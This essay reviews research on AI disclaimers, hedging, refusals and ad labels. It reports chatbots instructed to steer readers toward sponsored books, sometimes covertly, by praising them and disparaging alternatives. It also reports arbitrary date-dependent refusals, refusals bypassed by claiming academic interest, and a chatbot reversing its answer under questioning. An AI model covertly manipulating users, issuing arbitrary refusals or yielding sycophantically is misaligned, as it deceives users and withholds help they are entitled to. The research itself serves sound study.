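Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism, which is recognising that an answer may need checking, from verification and from reliance. They also distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding. Someone who asks an airline's chatbot about a refund may doubt the reply but be too busy to check it. They may read the airline's policy but misunderstand it, or ignore the reply without finding out whether it was true.

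All 18 studies that the review classifies examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine scepticism. When a warning fails in one of the 16 studies that don't examine scepticism, it is often unclear whether people never doubted the answer or doubted it but couldn't find the error. Clearer wording might create doubt, but people who already doubt an answer need an easier way to check it. The review concludes that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt and have the weakest and most mixed effects.

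More specific information has done better, though few studies have tested it. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people who learned what kinds of cases an AI system tended to get wrong detected more errors and relied on the system more appropriately across three tasks. Such a description can help even when every user sees the same one, because it applies to only some answers. It also has to be kept up to date, since a newer model may not have the same weaknesses.

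Users can be warned about a specific weakness and still not check for it. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then checked its summaries significantly more often, but not its mathematics. Some already trusted ChatGPT with maths, and some blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines. Chi Vu, one of the researchers, said that competing pressures had overridden the message. With today's strongest assistants, the students' confidence about mathematics would often be justified, so the same warning could now lead people to check the wrong things.

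Professionals who know that AI makes errors can still miss them. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose version of ChatGPT gave suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions. All of the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but the errors still lowered their scores after 20 hours of training, far more than any footer warning provides.

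Lawyers have even more reason to check, because judges can punish them for citing cases that don't exist. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented precedent, promised not to do it again, and then cited more nonexistent cases in his next sentence. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists more than 1,400 cases in which courts have dealt with AI errors. It can't be used to count the lawyers a warning has helped, because it leaves out those who catch a fake citation before filing. Still, not knowing that AI makes mistakes can't explain why a lawyer would reoffend after a court has caught him.

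Companies also advertise the products they warn about. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised a $193,000 penalty against DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot as the equivalent of a human lawyer without evidence. Blanchard and colleagues argue that such marketing can suppress the doubt that a disclaimer is meant to raise. They also doubt that disclosure gives organisations much legal protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. In *Heppner*, by contrast, the privacy policy counted against the user. The rulings concern different areas of law, but they show that publishing information doesn't always shift responsibility onto the reader.

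### The decline of medical disclaimers

An assistant can also include a disclaimer in its answer, separate from the footer in the company's app. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted how often language models did so when asked about health. They assembled 500 questions from common internet searches, with 100 on each of five topics: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication, mental health, and test results. Between February and April 2025, they asked 17 models from five companies each question three times.

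The researchers searched for phrases such as "I am an AI" and reviewed answers by hand. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to consult a doctor did not count.

| Year of the models | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
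| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The starting figure of 26.3% comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication safety. The 2024 average also combines very different rates across companies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2% of answers, and if all nine models count equally, the other eight averaged little more than 1%. Of the four 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never gave a disclaimer, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in about 2% of answers.

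Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 medical images and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, which alone would bring an equal average of the four 2025 models to about 10%. Disclaimers on images did become rarer, but probably by less than reported.

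Other counts are much higher. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, cite studies that found disclaimers in about 70% to 100% of chatbots' health answers, though they also mention research documenting their removal. Definitions could explain some of the gap, since a looser one would count an answer that ends by recommending a doctor. Sharma and colleagues' count shows that models stopped describing themselves as unqualified, but not that they stopped sending people to doctors. The way researchers access the models also matters. Sharma and colleagues used developer interfaces (APIs), which leave out the consumer app's footer and any special instructions.

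The more accurate models were at reading images, the less often they gave disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues consider this dangerous because even a very accurate model isn't a substitute for professional care. But if disclaimers mainly lower trust in correct and incorrect answers alike, dropping them from a more accurate model could do more good than harm. Which view is right depends on how the disclaimers had affected patients.

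### What patients lose without them

The most encouraging result for disclaimers comes from *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), which predates today's chatbots. In the study, 32 people read medication questions aloud to four simulated voice assistants. All of the advice they received was potentially harmful, such as a recommendation of common painkillers for someone with asthma who was taking a blood thinner. Half of the answers ended with a spoken statement that the information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor".

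Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 trials with the disclaimer and 4 of the 64 without it, a large and statistically significant difference. Even so, they chose something else in most of the trials with the disclaimer, and they said they would follow the harmful advice in 42% of all trials. A voice assistant's disclaimer is harder to miss than small print, and this one named somebody to ask. Every answer was harmful, so the experiment couldn't show how often the disclaimer would send people to a doctor unnecessarily.

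Half of the answers began by repeating the question correctly, and half began with a garbled version of it. People took the harmful advice 33 times after a correct repetition and 21 times after a garbled one. They apparently treated being understood as a sign that the advice was sound. In interviews, participants described the repetition as part of the exchange and the disclaimer as a canned addition they would have heard whatever they said. Some found the disclaimer responsible or reassuring, others found it obvious, and one summed it up as "Cover Yourself". Several expected to stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time.

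Denecke and Gabarron found no consistent effect from disclaimers in a survey of 115 people, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. Participants read 15 short chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever, and said whether they would follow the advice or seek a second opinion. The share who wanted a second opinion ranged from about half to almost nine in ten for answers with disclaimers, and varied just as widely for answers without them.

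The survey could hardly have isolated the effect of disclaimers, because its 15 answers did not cover all the combinations of accuracy, tone and disclaimer. Seven answers had disclaimers, but only one of the five inaccurate answers did. The wording of the disclaimers also varied, everyone saw the answers in the same order, and the researchers judged accuracy without a clinician. The clearest result was that participants trusted inaccurate advice less than accurate advice, by about two points on a seven-point scale. They could often spot bad advice unaided, but not reliably. When the chatbot attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration, 36% of participants thought the advice was accurate.

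Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, varied the position of disclaimers on short texts about medicine, finance and AI. The 52 participants gave 378 sets of ratings, including how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Neither bold type nor a banner at the top significantly changed the influence ratings. That measure is doubtful, since people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.40 for the highest-rated version. The participants' comments are more useful. Some took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest and aware of its limits, which made them trust it more.

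None of these three studies tested a current assistant on people with real symptoms. Together they give little reason to think that restoring "I am not a doctor" to every answer would protect many patients. Some of the danger also comes from how people use the models. In a trial by Bean and colleagues, summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, three older models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. Members of the public using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than people using their ordinary resources. Saying that the model is not a doctor does not help a patient who leaves out a key symptom or misunderstands a correct reply.

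Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers on every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting them is the more promising part of the proposal, and some of the models they tested already did this to a degree. GPT-4 Turbo added disclaimers to 34% of its answers about mammograms overall, but to 52% of those about the most suspicious ones. A disclaimer that appears more often in serious cases gives the patient some information about how serious the case may be, though not about whether the model has read the image correctly. For urgent symptoms, a plain instruction is better still. Denecke and Gabarron's survey includes an answer to a user with chest pain, which said that it could be a heart attack and to call emergency services immediately. Sharma and colleagues' definition of a disclaimer would not have covered that instruction.

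## Assistants that hedge or decline to advise

A footer is the same under every answer, but an assistant can hedge when it is likely to be wrong and refuse to give help that it isn't fit to give. Users would then have a reason to doubt some answers more than others, but only if the assistant hedges and refuses where it is unreliable, which it often fails to do.

### An early test of "I'm not sure"

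Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 online workers in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. Participants could use any source, including web search. Of the 404, 114 worked without AI, while the other 290 also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chose the questions so that four of the eight answers were wrong.

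One group saw the answers without hedges. For two other groups, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers. One of these groups saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
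| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the system, out of 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | not asked |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with no hedges, reducing agreement with the AI by six points and raising accuracy by nine. The people without AI never saw its answers, so their 58.4% agreement with it reflects how often people would reach the same conclusion on their own.

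Hedges placed at random can't show which answers are right, but they helped here because the AI was right only half the time and the web was a better source. People in the first-person group did their own search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. They were also better at rejecting wrong answers that had no hedge, getting 43.6% of those questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. The hedges seem to have made them warier of the whole system, as a general warning might.

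Hedging at random might not help users of a more accurate assistant. In the impersonal group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, random hedges help only if the assistant is wrong more than about 43% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time, users would give about ten fewer correct answers for every hundred random hedges. In the first-person group, the break-even error rate is about 26%, and users would give about two fewer correct answers. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, and people might react differently to an assistant they know to be good. Still, the experiment doesn't support adding "I'm not sure" at random to a highly accurate assistant's answers.

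### Hedges that follow the errors

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, gets 90 right, and hedges on 20. The table compares three ways of placing the hedges. In one column, the user checks every hedged answer against a reliable source. In the next, the user has no such source and replaces every hedged answer with a guess that is right half the time.

| Placement of the hedges | Wrong answers among the 20 hedged | Wrong answers among the 80 unhedged | Right decisions if the user checks | Right decisions if the user guesses |
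|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on wrong answers | 8 | 2 | 98 | 88 |
| At random | 2 | 8 | 92 | 82 |
| Mostly on easy questions | 1 | 9 | 91 | 81 |

A user who accepts every answer makes 90 right decisions out of 100. Checking the hedged answers raises this to 98 if the hedges are well placed, but only to 92 if they are random, for the same amount of checking. A user who can only guess does better to accept the hedged answers too, even when the hedges are well placed, because 12 of those 20 answers are right.

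To hedge in the right places, an assistant needs to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, which researchers can treat as a measure of its confidence but users normally don't see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this confidence in versions of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with the judgments of people who read the models' answers and explanations. The models' confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For people who had read the ordinary explanations, the figure was only 59% to 60%. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about their errors that didn't reach readers.

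In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their hidden confidence. Readers' confidence rose and fell with the wording. When the researchers then analyzed only the responses in which the wording matched the model's confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than readers of the ordinary explanations had been. This analysis simulates an assistant that hedges accurately, although no participant used one.

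The matched wording did not improve participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions. It helped them recognize which of the model's answers to doubt, but they knew too little physics or history to find better ones. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who chose a different answer from the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They were like the guesser in the table, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web.

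*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that the confidence of current commercial models still exceeds their accuracy on average. The models are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, give more nuanced estimates of their confidence.

Uniform overconfidence would be fairly easy to correct. If a model is right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%, its developer can raise the confidence level below which it hedges. It is harder to correct a model that is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because a single cut-off would produce too few hedges on the hard questions and needless ones on the easy questions. In a bad case, the result would resemble the bottom row of the table.

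### Wording, length and sources

For a hedge to work, users also have to interpret it as the developer intended. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports an experiment that varied only the phrase introducing an answer. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Their responses to phrases between these extremes were less predictable. They relied on 52% of answers introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's" but 84% of those introduced by "I'm pretty confident it's". A developer therefore can't assume that users will take "pretty sure" to mean a 70% chance of being right.

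People also draw conclusions about why the assistant is unsure. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 participants who had seen hedges about this, and 102 thought the system had been unable to answer that particular question, perhaps because it had found conflicting information. Participants who read "I'm not sure" were more likely to blame the AI's limitations than those who read "It's not clear" (20.7% versus 7.4%). The "It's not clear" group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question.

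The reason an assistant is uncertain affects what the user should do next. If the assistant lacks the answer, a pharmacist or a good website may have it, but if doctors themselves disagree, more searching will mostly turn up the disagreement. When an assistant can distinguish these cases, its reply should give the reason, for example that trials of a treatment have had mixed results.

The rest of an answer can undercut a hedge. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without making them better at judging whether it was right. Ibrahim and colleagues, citing Metzger and colleagues (2024), describe how citations, structured responses, assertive phrasing and a confident tone can make a model seem like an expert. An assistant's admission that it might be mistaken may therefore have less effect when five confident paragraphs with headings and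 references follow it. Steyvers and colleagues also suggest that models trained on people's preferences may learn to write overly convincing explanations, because people prefer long, detailed ones.

Telling a model to sound doubtful can introduce errors. In one question, Steyvers and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about a moving cart that hits another and sticks to it. The model correctly answered that both carts then have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it justified the doubt by adding that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

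Sources give users a way to check an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation also reduced overreliance when people noticed them, but a fluent assistant may produce few noticeable ones. A hedge is therefore more useful with a link to the relevant page, because the user knows that the answer needs checking and has somewhere to start.

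### Hedges in real conversations

Participants in these experiments were paid to judge answers. Biswas and Lin instead studied people's own conversations, using the collection in which users visibly questioned 28.7% of checkable answers. They separated checking, where the user asks for evidence or confirmation, from challenging, where the user disputes the answer or proposes another. They then compared users' replies to answers with and without uncertain wording, controlling for topic, model, answer length and the answer's place in the conversation.

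Hedges made little difference to whether users checked or challenged an answer. Relative to accepting the answer, checking was 1.10 times as likely after a hedge, and challenging was 1.04 times as likely. If 20 users would otherwise check for every 100 who accept, a ratio of 1.10 means that 22 would check after a hedge. In requests for technical help, users checked slightly more after a hedge (1.08) and challenged less (0.86), perhaps because they could try a suggested fix and report what happened.

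The association may be weak partly because uncertain wording is so common. Biswas and Lin detected it in 62% of answers from xAI's chatbot Grok. Their method counts phrases as mild as "may be", and in a small sample of flagged phrases, only 72% actually expressed uncertainty. An explicit "I'm not sure" could have a larger effect than this mixture suggests. The transcripts also leave out web searches, which first-person hedges encouraged in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

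The data can't show whether hedging causes scrutiny, because assistants hedge on different questions from those they answer flatly. Answers with web links also drew more checking and challenging, but this doesn't show that links make an answer less believable. Scrutiny also depended a good deal on the conversation. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable answers, users questioned more than 70% of those answers. The topic, the kind of request and the stage of the conversation together predicted users' reactions better than the features of the answer did, though neither set of factors predicted them well.

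### What people infer from a refusal

An assistant asked whether two medicines are safe together may reply that it can't give medical advice. The user might conclude that it doesn't know, that a company rule forbids it to answer, or that the company is protecting itself from a lawsuit. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants gave the last two explanations even for hedges. One thought the system expressed uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility". Some users would probably suspect the same of an outright refusal.

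An assistant may say "I can't help with that" because it doesn't know the answer or because it is following a rule. In the first case, the refusal is useful evidence about its expertise, but in the second it is almost no evidence of whether its answer would have been right. A user who mistakes a rule for ignorance may stop trusting the assistant on related questions that it answers well. Another user may assume that, since the assistant refuses some questions, it must be competent whenever it does answer.

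Refusals provoke more visible resistance than hedges. In Biswas and Lin's data, the relative probability of checking was 1.83 times as high when an answer contained a refusal, and that of challenging was 2.09 times as high. The ratio for challenging rose to 2.93 when people were looking for information. These refusals were partial, because the analysis covered only answers that also made a checkable claim or recommendation, and they numbered 2,159 among more than 368,000 answers. A user who objects to a refusal may want the missing help, so the objection doesn't show that they think less of the assistant's knowledge.

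### A chatbot that gives no advice

*Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) describes CASELy, a chatbot that helps university students reflect on difficult situations. It asks one question at a time, based on what the student has written, and ends with a summary in the student's own language. Its main principle is to decline to advise, and it is meant to offer no recommendations or interpretations in the dialogue either, so that students have less reason to treat it as an authority.

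Hassan and colleagues tried the chatbot on four software engineering students. Three talked to it, and one did the same written exercise without the dialogue. All four filled in a questionnaire about the experience and gave interviews. The dialogue group's overall score was 1.50, and the other student's was 0.

The researchers conclude that limiting what a chatbot does can achieve calibrated trust, but they didn't measure calibration. Their questionnaire covered user experience, and they didn't record whether the students relied on the system when they should have. The comparison group had only one student, whose mood or taste could explain the whole difference in scores.

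Interviews can still reveal reactions that a questionnaire would miss. One student appreciated that the chatbot had said, "your decision, I respect that." Other remarks are more ambiguous than Hassan and colleagues allow. A student said that although the chatbot was a bot, you were talking with someone "real". Hassan and colleagues treat this as a sign that the student recognised the system's limits, but it could equally be anthropomorphism. They present another remark as evidence that the chatbot doesn't flatter, but as printed, the student says it tells you that you think correctly whether or not you do.

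CASELy also gives some advice. Before the dialogue starts, it scores the student on five social and emotional skills and suggests exercises. Prompting users to reflect instead of advising them may still suit personal decisions, where the user knows the situation better than the assistant and has to live with the choice. It suits factual questions much less, because someone who doesn't know whether two medicines interact can't find out by reflecting.

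### Refusals that depended on the date

In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, Doherty, Pracjek and colleagues (2026), who work at a homeopathy foundation, tested whether four free chatbots would recommend the same remedies as practitioners at the foundation's teaching clinic. Incidentally, they found inconsistent refusals. Homeopathy uses extremely diluted substances, and there is no good evidence that it works better than a placebo. Agreement with a practitioner therefore doesn't show that a chatbot was right, but the refusals are still informative.

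Between May and August 2025, the researchers entered notes from 100 cases into each chatbot and recorded 17 refusals to recommend a remedy. Sixteen of these fell on four days, including ten on 12 August. One chatbot made ten of the 17 refusals, and the other three refused only on 12 August. The complaints included coughs, sore throats, conjunctivitis and a urinary tract infection. All four chatbots refused in only one case, a sore throat with hoarseness.

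One chatbot refused a case on 12 August that it had answered on 8 August. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it was following stricter medical guidelines. A chatbot's account of its own rules is weak evidence, but the clustering of dates also suggests that the rules had changed. Doherty and colleagues infer that refusals depended more on changes to the software than on how ill the person was. A user who saw a refusal on 12 August might have thought their cough had become more dangerous since the previous week.

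The researchers could often get round the refusals by rewording the request. When they said their interest in a remedy was academic, the chatbots usually discussed possible ones, though without saying how much to take or how often. The refusals would therefore mostly affect users who took them at face value, and a user's persistence has no obvious connection with how much danger they are in.

Questioning an answer was also an unreliable way to check it. Doherty and colleagues asked one chatbot 75 times why it hadn't chosen the practitioner's remedy. It reconsidered its list 65 times and switched its main recommendation to the practitioner's choice 44 times. A chatbot that changes its answer so readily offers little independent confirmation, although Biswas and Lin would count a user's "Are you sure?" as checking.

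Doherty and colleagues warn that arbitrary refusals may lead people to disregard valid safety advice. This is plausible, but they didn't study users' reactions. They also have a stake in how chatbots compare with live practitioners. The four products have changed since 2025, so the study is better evidence that refusals can be arbitrary than of how often they are arbitrary now.

### Refusing, referring and answering plainly

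When an assistant refuses to answer at all, people turn to whatever other help they have. This can work well, as in Kim and colleagues' study, where people without AI answered more questions correctly than people who saw the AI's unhedged answers. But that result depended on how often the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, people who saw its answers scored 88.5%, compared with 77.9% for people without AI. When it was wrong, people who saw its answers scored 33.0%, compared with 64.7% for people without AI.

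If those rates held for an assistant that was right 95% of the time, people would answer about 86% of questions correctly with its help and about 77% if it refused. Answering and refusing would lead to equally many correct answers if the assistant were right about three-quarters of the time. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which favours answering, because a wrong answer about a dose can do more harm than several right ones do good. It also assumes that people who are refused an answer will search as diligently as participants who were paid to find it. Refusal is worse than calculated here for someone who gives up or can't afford the doctor the assistant refers them to.

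A refusal can also mislead users about what AI can do. If an assistant stops because the service isn't authorised to prescribe, "As an AI, I can't give medical advice" misstates the reason. "This service isn't authorised to prescribe" would be accurate and would not imply that the assistant knows nothing about the medicine.

An assistant that lacks the ability to advise can explain specifically why. If someone describes a changing mole, it can say that a description isn't enough to rule out cancer and that a doctor needs to look at the skin. The user then knows why the assistant won't assess the mole and what a doctor can add. If the assistant said only that it isn't a doctor, both would be unclear, and the user might respond by describing the mole in more detail.

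Most requests leave room for a response between refusing and simply answering. For example, a woman might report a burning pain when she urinates. After a full refusal, she would know to ask someone else but not how soon. An assistant that gives partial help with a referral could explain that the symptoms suggest a urinary tract infection, that she may need antibiotics from a doctor or pharmacist, and that fever or back pain would make it urgent. A plain answer without a referral would be enough if she had asked what the infection is or how an antibiotic works, but it would be incomplete here because she can't prescribe herself the antibiotic.

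Partial help has its own weaknesses. If every answer ends by recommending a professional, the recommendation becomes as uninformative as a footer, and users can't tell an urgent referral from a routine one. The help may also contradict the assistant's disclaimer, as Claude's help with Bradley Heppner's defence strategy contradicted its legal disclaimer. A user who gets both has good reason to treat the disclaimer as a formality.

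Plain answers avoid this contradiction, and they can include unwelcome facts that a refusal leaves out. One of the 17 refusals Doherty and colleagues recorded was for the urinary tract infection. The chatbot was right not to recommend a homeopathic remedy, but a user who got only a refusal could have reworded the request or tried another chatbot. If the chatbot had explained that homeopathy hasn't been shown to cure these infections, and that an untreated one can spread to the kidneys, the user would have had a reason to stop looking for a homeopathic remedy and see a doctor.

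## "Sponsored" labels in a shopping chatbot

Hedges and referrals help users judge whether an answer is right, but someone asking which suitcase to buy also needs to know whether a seller has paid to influence the answer. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. It labels the ads and says they don't affect what ChatGPT writes. Experiments in which chatbots promoted sponsored products suggest that keeping ads out of the answer matters much more than labeling them.

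### Ads in ChatGPT

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would always be labeled "sponsored", stay visually separate from the answer and not influence it. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads usually appear below the answer and come from a separate system, and the model that writes the answers has no access to an ad unless the user picks "Ask ChatGPT" from the ad's menu.

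OpenAI's ad system uses what the user is discussing to choose ads, and may also use past chats and memories if personalisation is on. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants from several messages and runs an auction among advertisers. Someone planning a dinner may therefore see an ad for a meal kit that suits the recipe ChatGPT has just suggested, and could mistake the match for a recommendation. The example ad in OpenAI's announcement has a note below it saying that ads don't influence the answers.

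The programme has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on 31 August that ads were available in more than 40 countries and earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Only people on the Free and Go plans see them. Free users can switch them off, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. In August, Modern Retail (2026) described a new carousel format that shows several products side by side, and in October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced picture ads.

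OpenAI also changed its ad rules four times between March and August, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). Some health and finance companies can now advertise, though OpenAI says it doesn't place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics.

In March, OpenAI said that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but gave no figures. Trust should stay steady if the ads don't affect the answers. But it would also stay steady if users hadn't noticed the ads or had never thought about who was paying, so the result doesn't show that their trust is calibrated.

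### An experiment with 2,012 readers

A company could also have the assistant itself promote products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well this works. They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read ebooks and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

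Each time a chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five closest matches, and the software picked one of them at random to be "sponsored". On the search page, two of every ten results were sponsored. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, and a much higher share would show that the promotion had worked. Each participant was in one of five conditions.

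| Condition | How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Put them at the top of the results, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | Showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | Chatbot had instructions to steer people towards them | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
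| Persuasion with warning and label | Same instructions, but participants knew some books were sponsored and which | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | Chatbot had instructions to steer people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The researchers measured detection by asking participants afterwards whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were actually sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

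Chat placement did not differ significantly from search placement, so the conversational format had little effect on its own. The effect came from the instruction to persuade, which worked about equally well with all five models. Only 22.3% of the persuasion group reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

Chatbots that had to hide their intentions persuaded fewer people, because they praised the sponsored books less and treated the alternatives more fairly. They still led about 14 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book than chat placement did, and only 14.6% of participants reported any bias. A company that cared about its reputation might accept less influence to make its persuasion harder to notice. Salvi and colleagues didn't test a label on concealed persuasion, so it isn't known whether a label would help people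 more when the sales pitch is harder to spot.

### How much the warning and label helped

Participants in the labelled group learned at the start that the chatbot would promote some products, and they saw "Sponsored" next to each of those books. They chose a sponsored book 5.7 percentage points less often than the group that had neither the warning nor the labels. The difference was not statistically significant, but the published standard errors are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about one point. Salvi and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

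Persuasion led about 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book than chat placement did. With the warning and label, the figure was still about 29. A reduction of 12.5 points, the most favourable end of the range, would lower it to about 22, leaving most of the effect in place.

The unlabelled group also took part in January, and the labelled group in February. The February experiment began the day OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT, and news about the ads may have made participants more suspicious of chatbots. If so, the effect of the disclosure itself was even smaller than 5.7 points.

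Participants were asked about bias, so the detection accuracy of 35.1% doesn't show that about two-thirds of them overlooked the labels. Someone who read every label and still considered the chatbot fair would score zero. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many participants registered that a book was sponsored but didn't connect the label to what the chatbot was telling them.

### A label on the book but not on the advice

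Much of the steering came from how the chatbots described the unsponsored books. In the persuasion condition, they used superlatives or emotional language for almost all the sponsored books and were much more likely to connect a sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes. They were also much more likely to add caveats to an unsponsored book (by 55 percentage points) or to describe it in a flat, minimal way (by 42 points). They rarely made demonstrably false claims.

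Conversations were more likely to end with a sponsored choice when the chatbot treated the alternatives worse, and this treatment predicted the outcome better than praise did. It may not have caused the outcome, because the chatbots chose their own tactics. For instance, a hesitant reader might have prompted the chatbot to give more caveats and also been easier to persuade.

Suppose a chatbot says that a thriller drags in the middle. The thriller has no sponsor, so the comment has no label, but it still helps the sponsor of the book shown next to the thriller. A reader who distrusts everything the chatbot says about labelled books could still be steered by what it says about unlabelled ones.

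The chatbots steered users toward sponsored books about as strongly with the disclosure as without it, whereas the advisers in the coin-jar experiment exaggerated more after disclosing their conflict of interest. Occasionally, a chatbot used the disclosure to promote a book by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The opening warning came closer than the labels to revealing the steering, since it said the chatbot would promote some products. But it didn't say the chatbot might also talk down the others. Participants saw the warning and labels together, so the experiment can't show what either would do alone. Disclosing the chatbot's instructions might work better, as disclosing intent has in other experiments.

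Participants also had little chance to act on their suspicions, because the researchers had asked them not to look the books up online. Shoppers at home can read reviews elsewhere after seeing a "Sponsored" label, so the label may be more useful to them than it was to participants.

### What the readers lost

The software picked the sponsored books at random, so they were on average as good a match as the others. A reader steered from one well-matched novel to another may have lost nothing. Some readers presumably missed the book they would have liked best of the five, but the experiment couldn't identify them.

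The researchers offered everyone a choice between the book and a $1 bonus. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots genuinely convinced people. Another explanation is that most people didn't care much which book they had chosen, since over 60% preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. People might be more resistant to a sales pitch, or check more carefully, when choosing a laptop or a loan.

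Participants then learned what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and could change their minds. The share keeping the book fell by about five points in all three persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell just as far among people who had seen the labels, which suggests that they learned something from the debriefing that they hadn't learned from the labels. Some of the fall may have been a reaction to the word "manipulation", since the share also fell by 3.2 points in the chat placement condition, where the chatbot hadn't argued for any book.

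### When the sponsored option costs twice as much

The cost of bad advice is easier to see in experiments with flights. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated a study by Wu and colleagues in which an AI travel assistant had two flights to Mumbai to offer. One cost $500 to $700. The other had a comparable schedule but cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the assistant's instructions mentioned that its airline had a sponsorship agreement with the booking site. The researchers wrote the customers' messages, so the results show what the models recommended but not how people would have responded.

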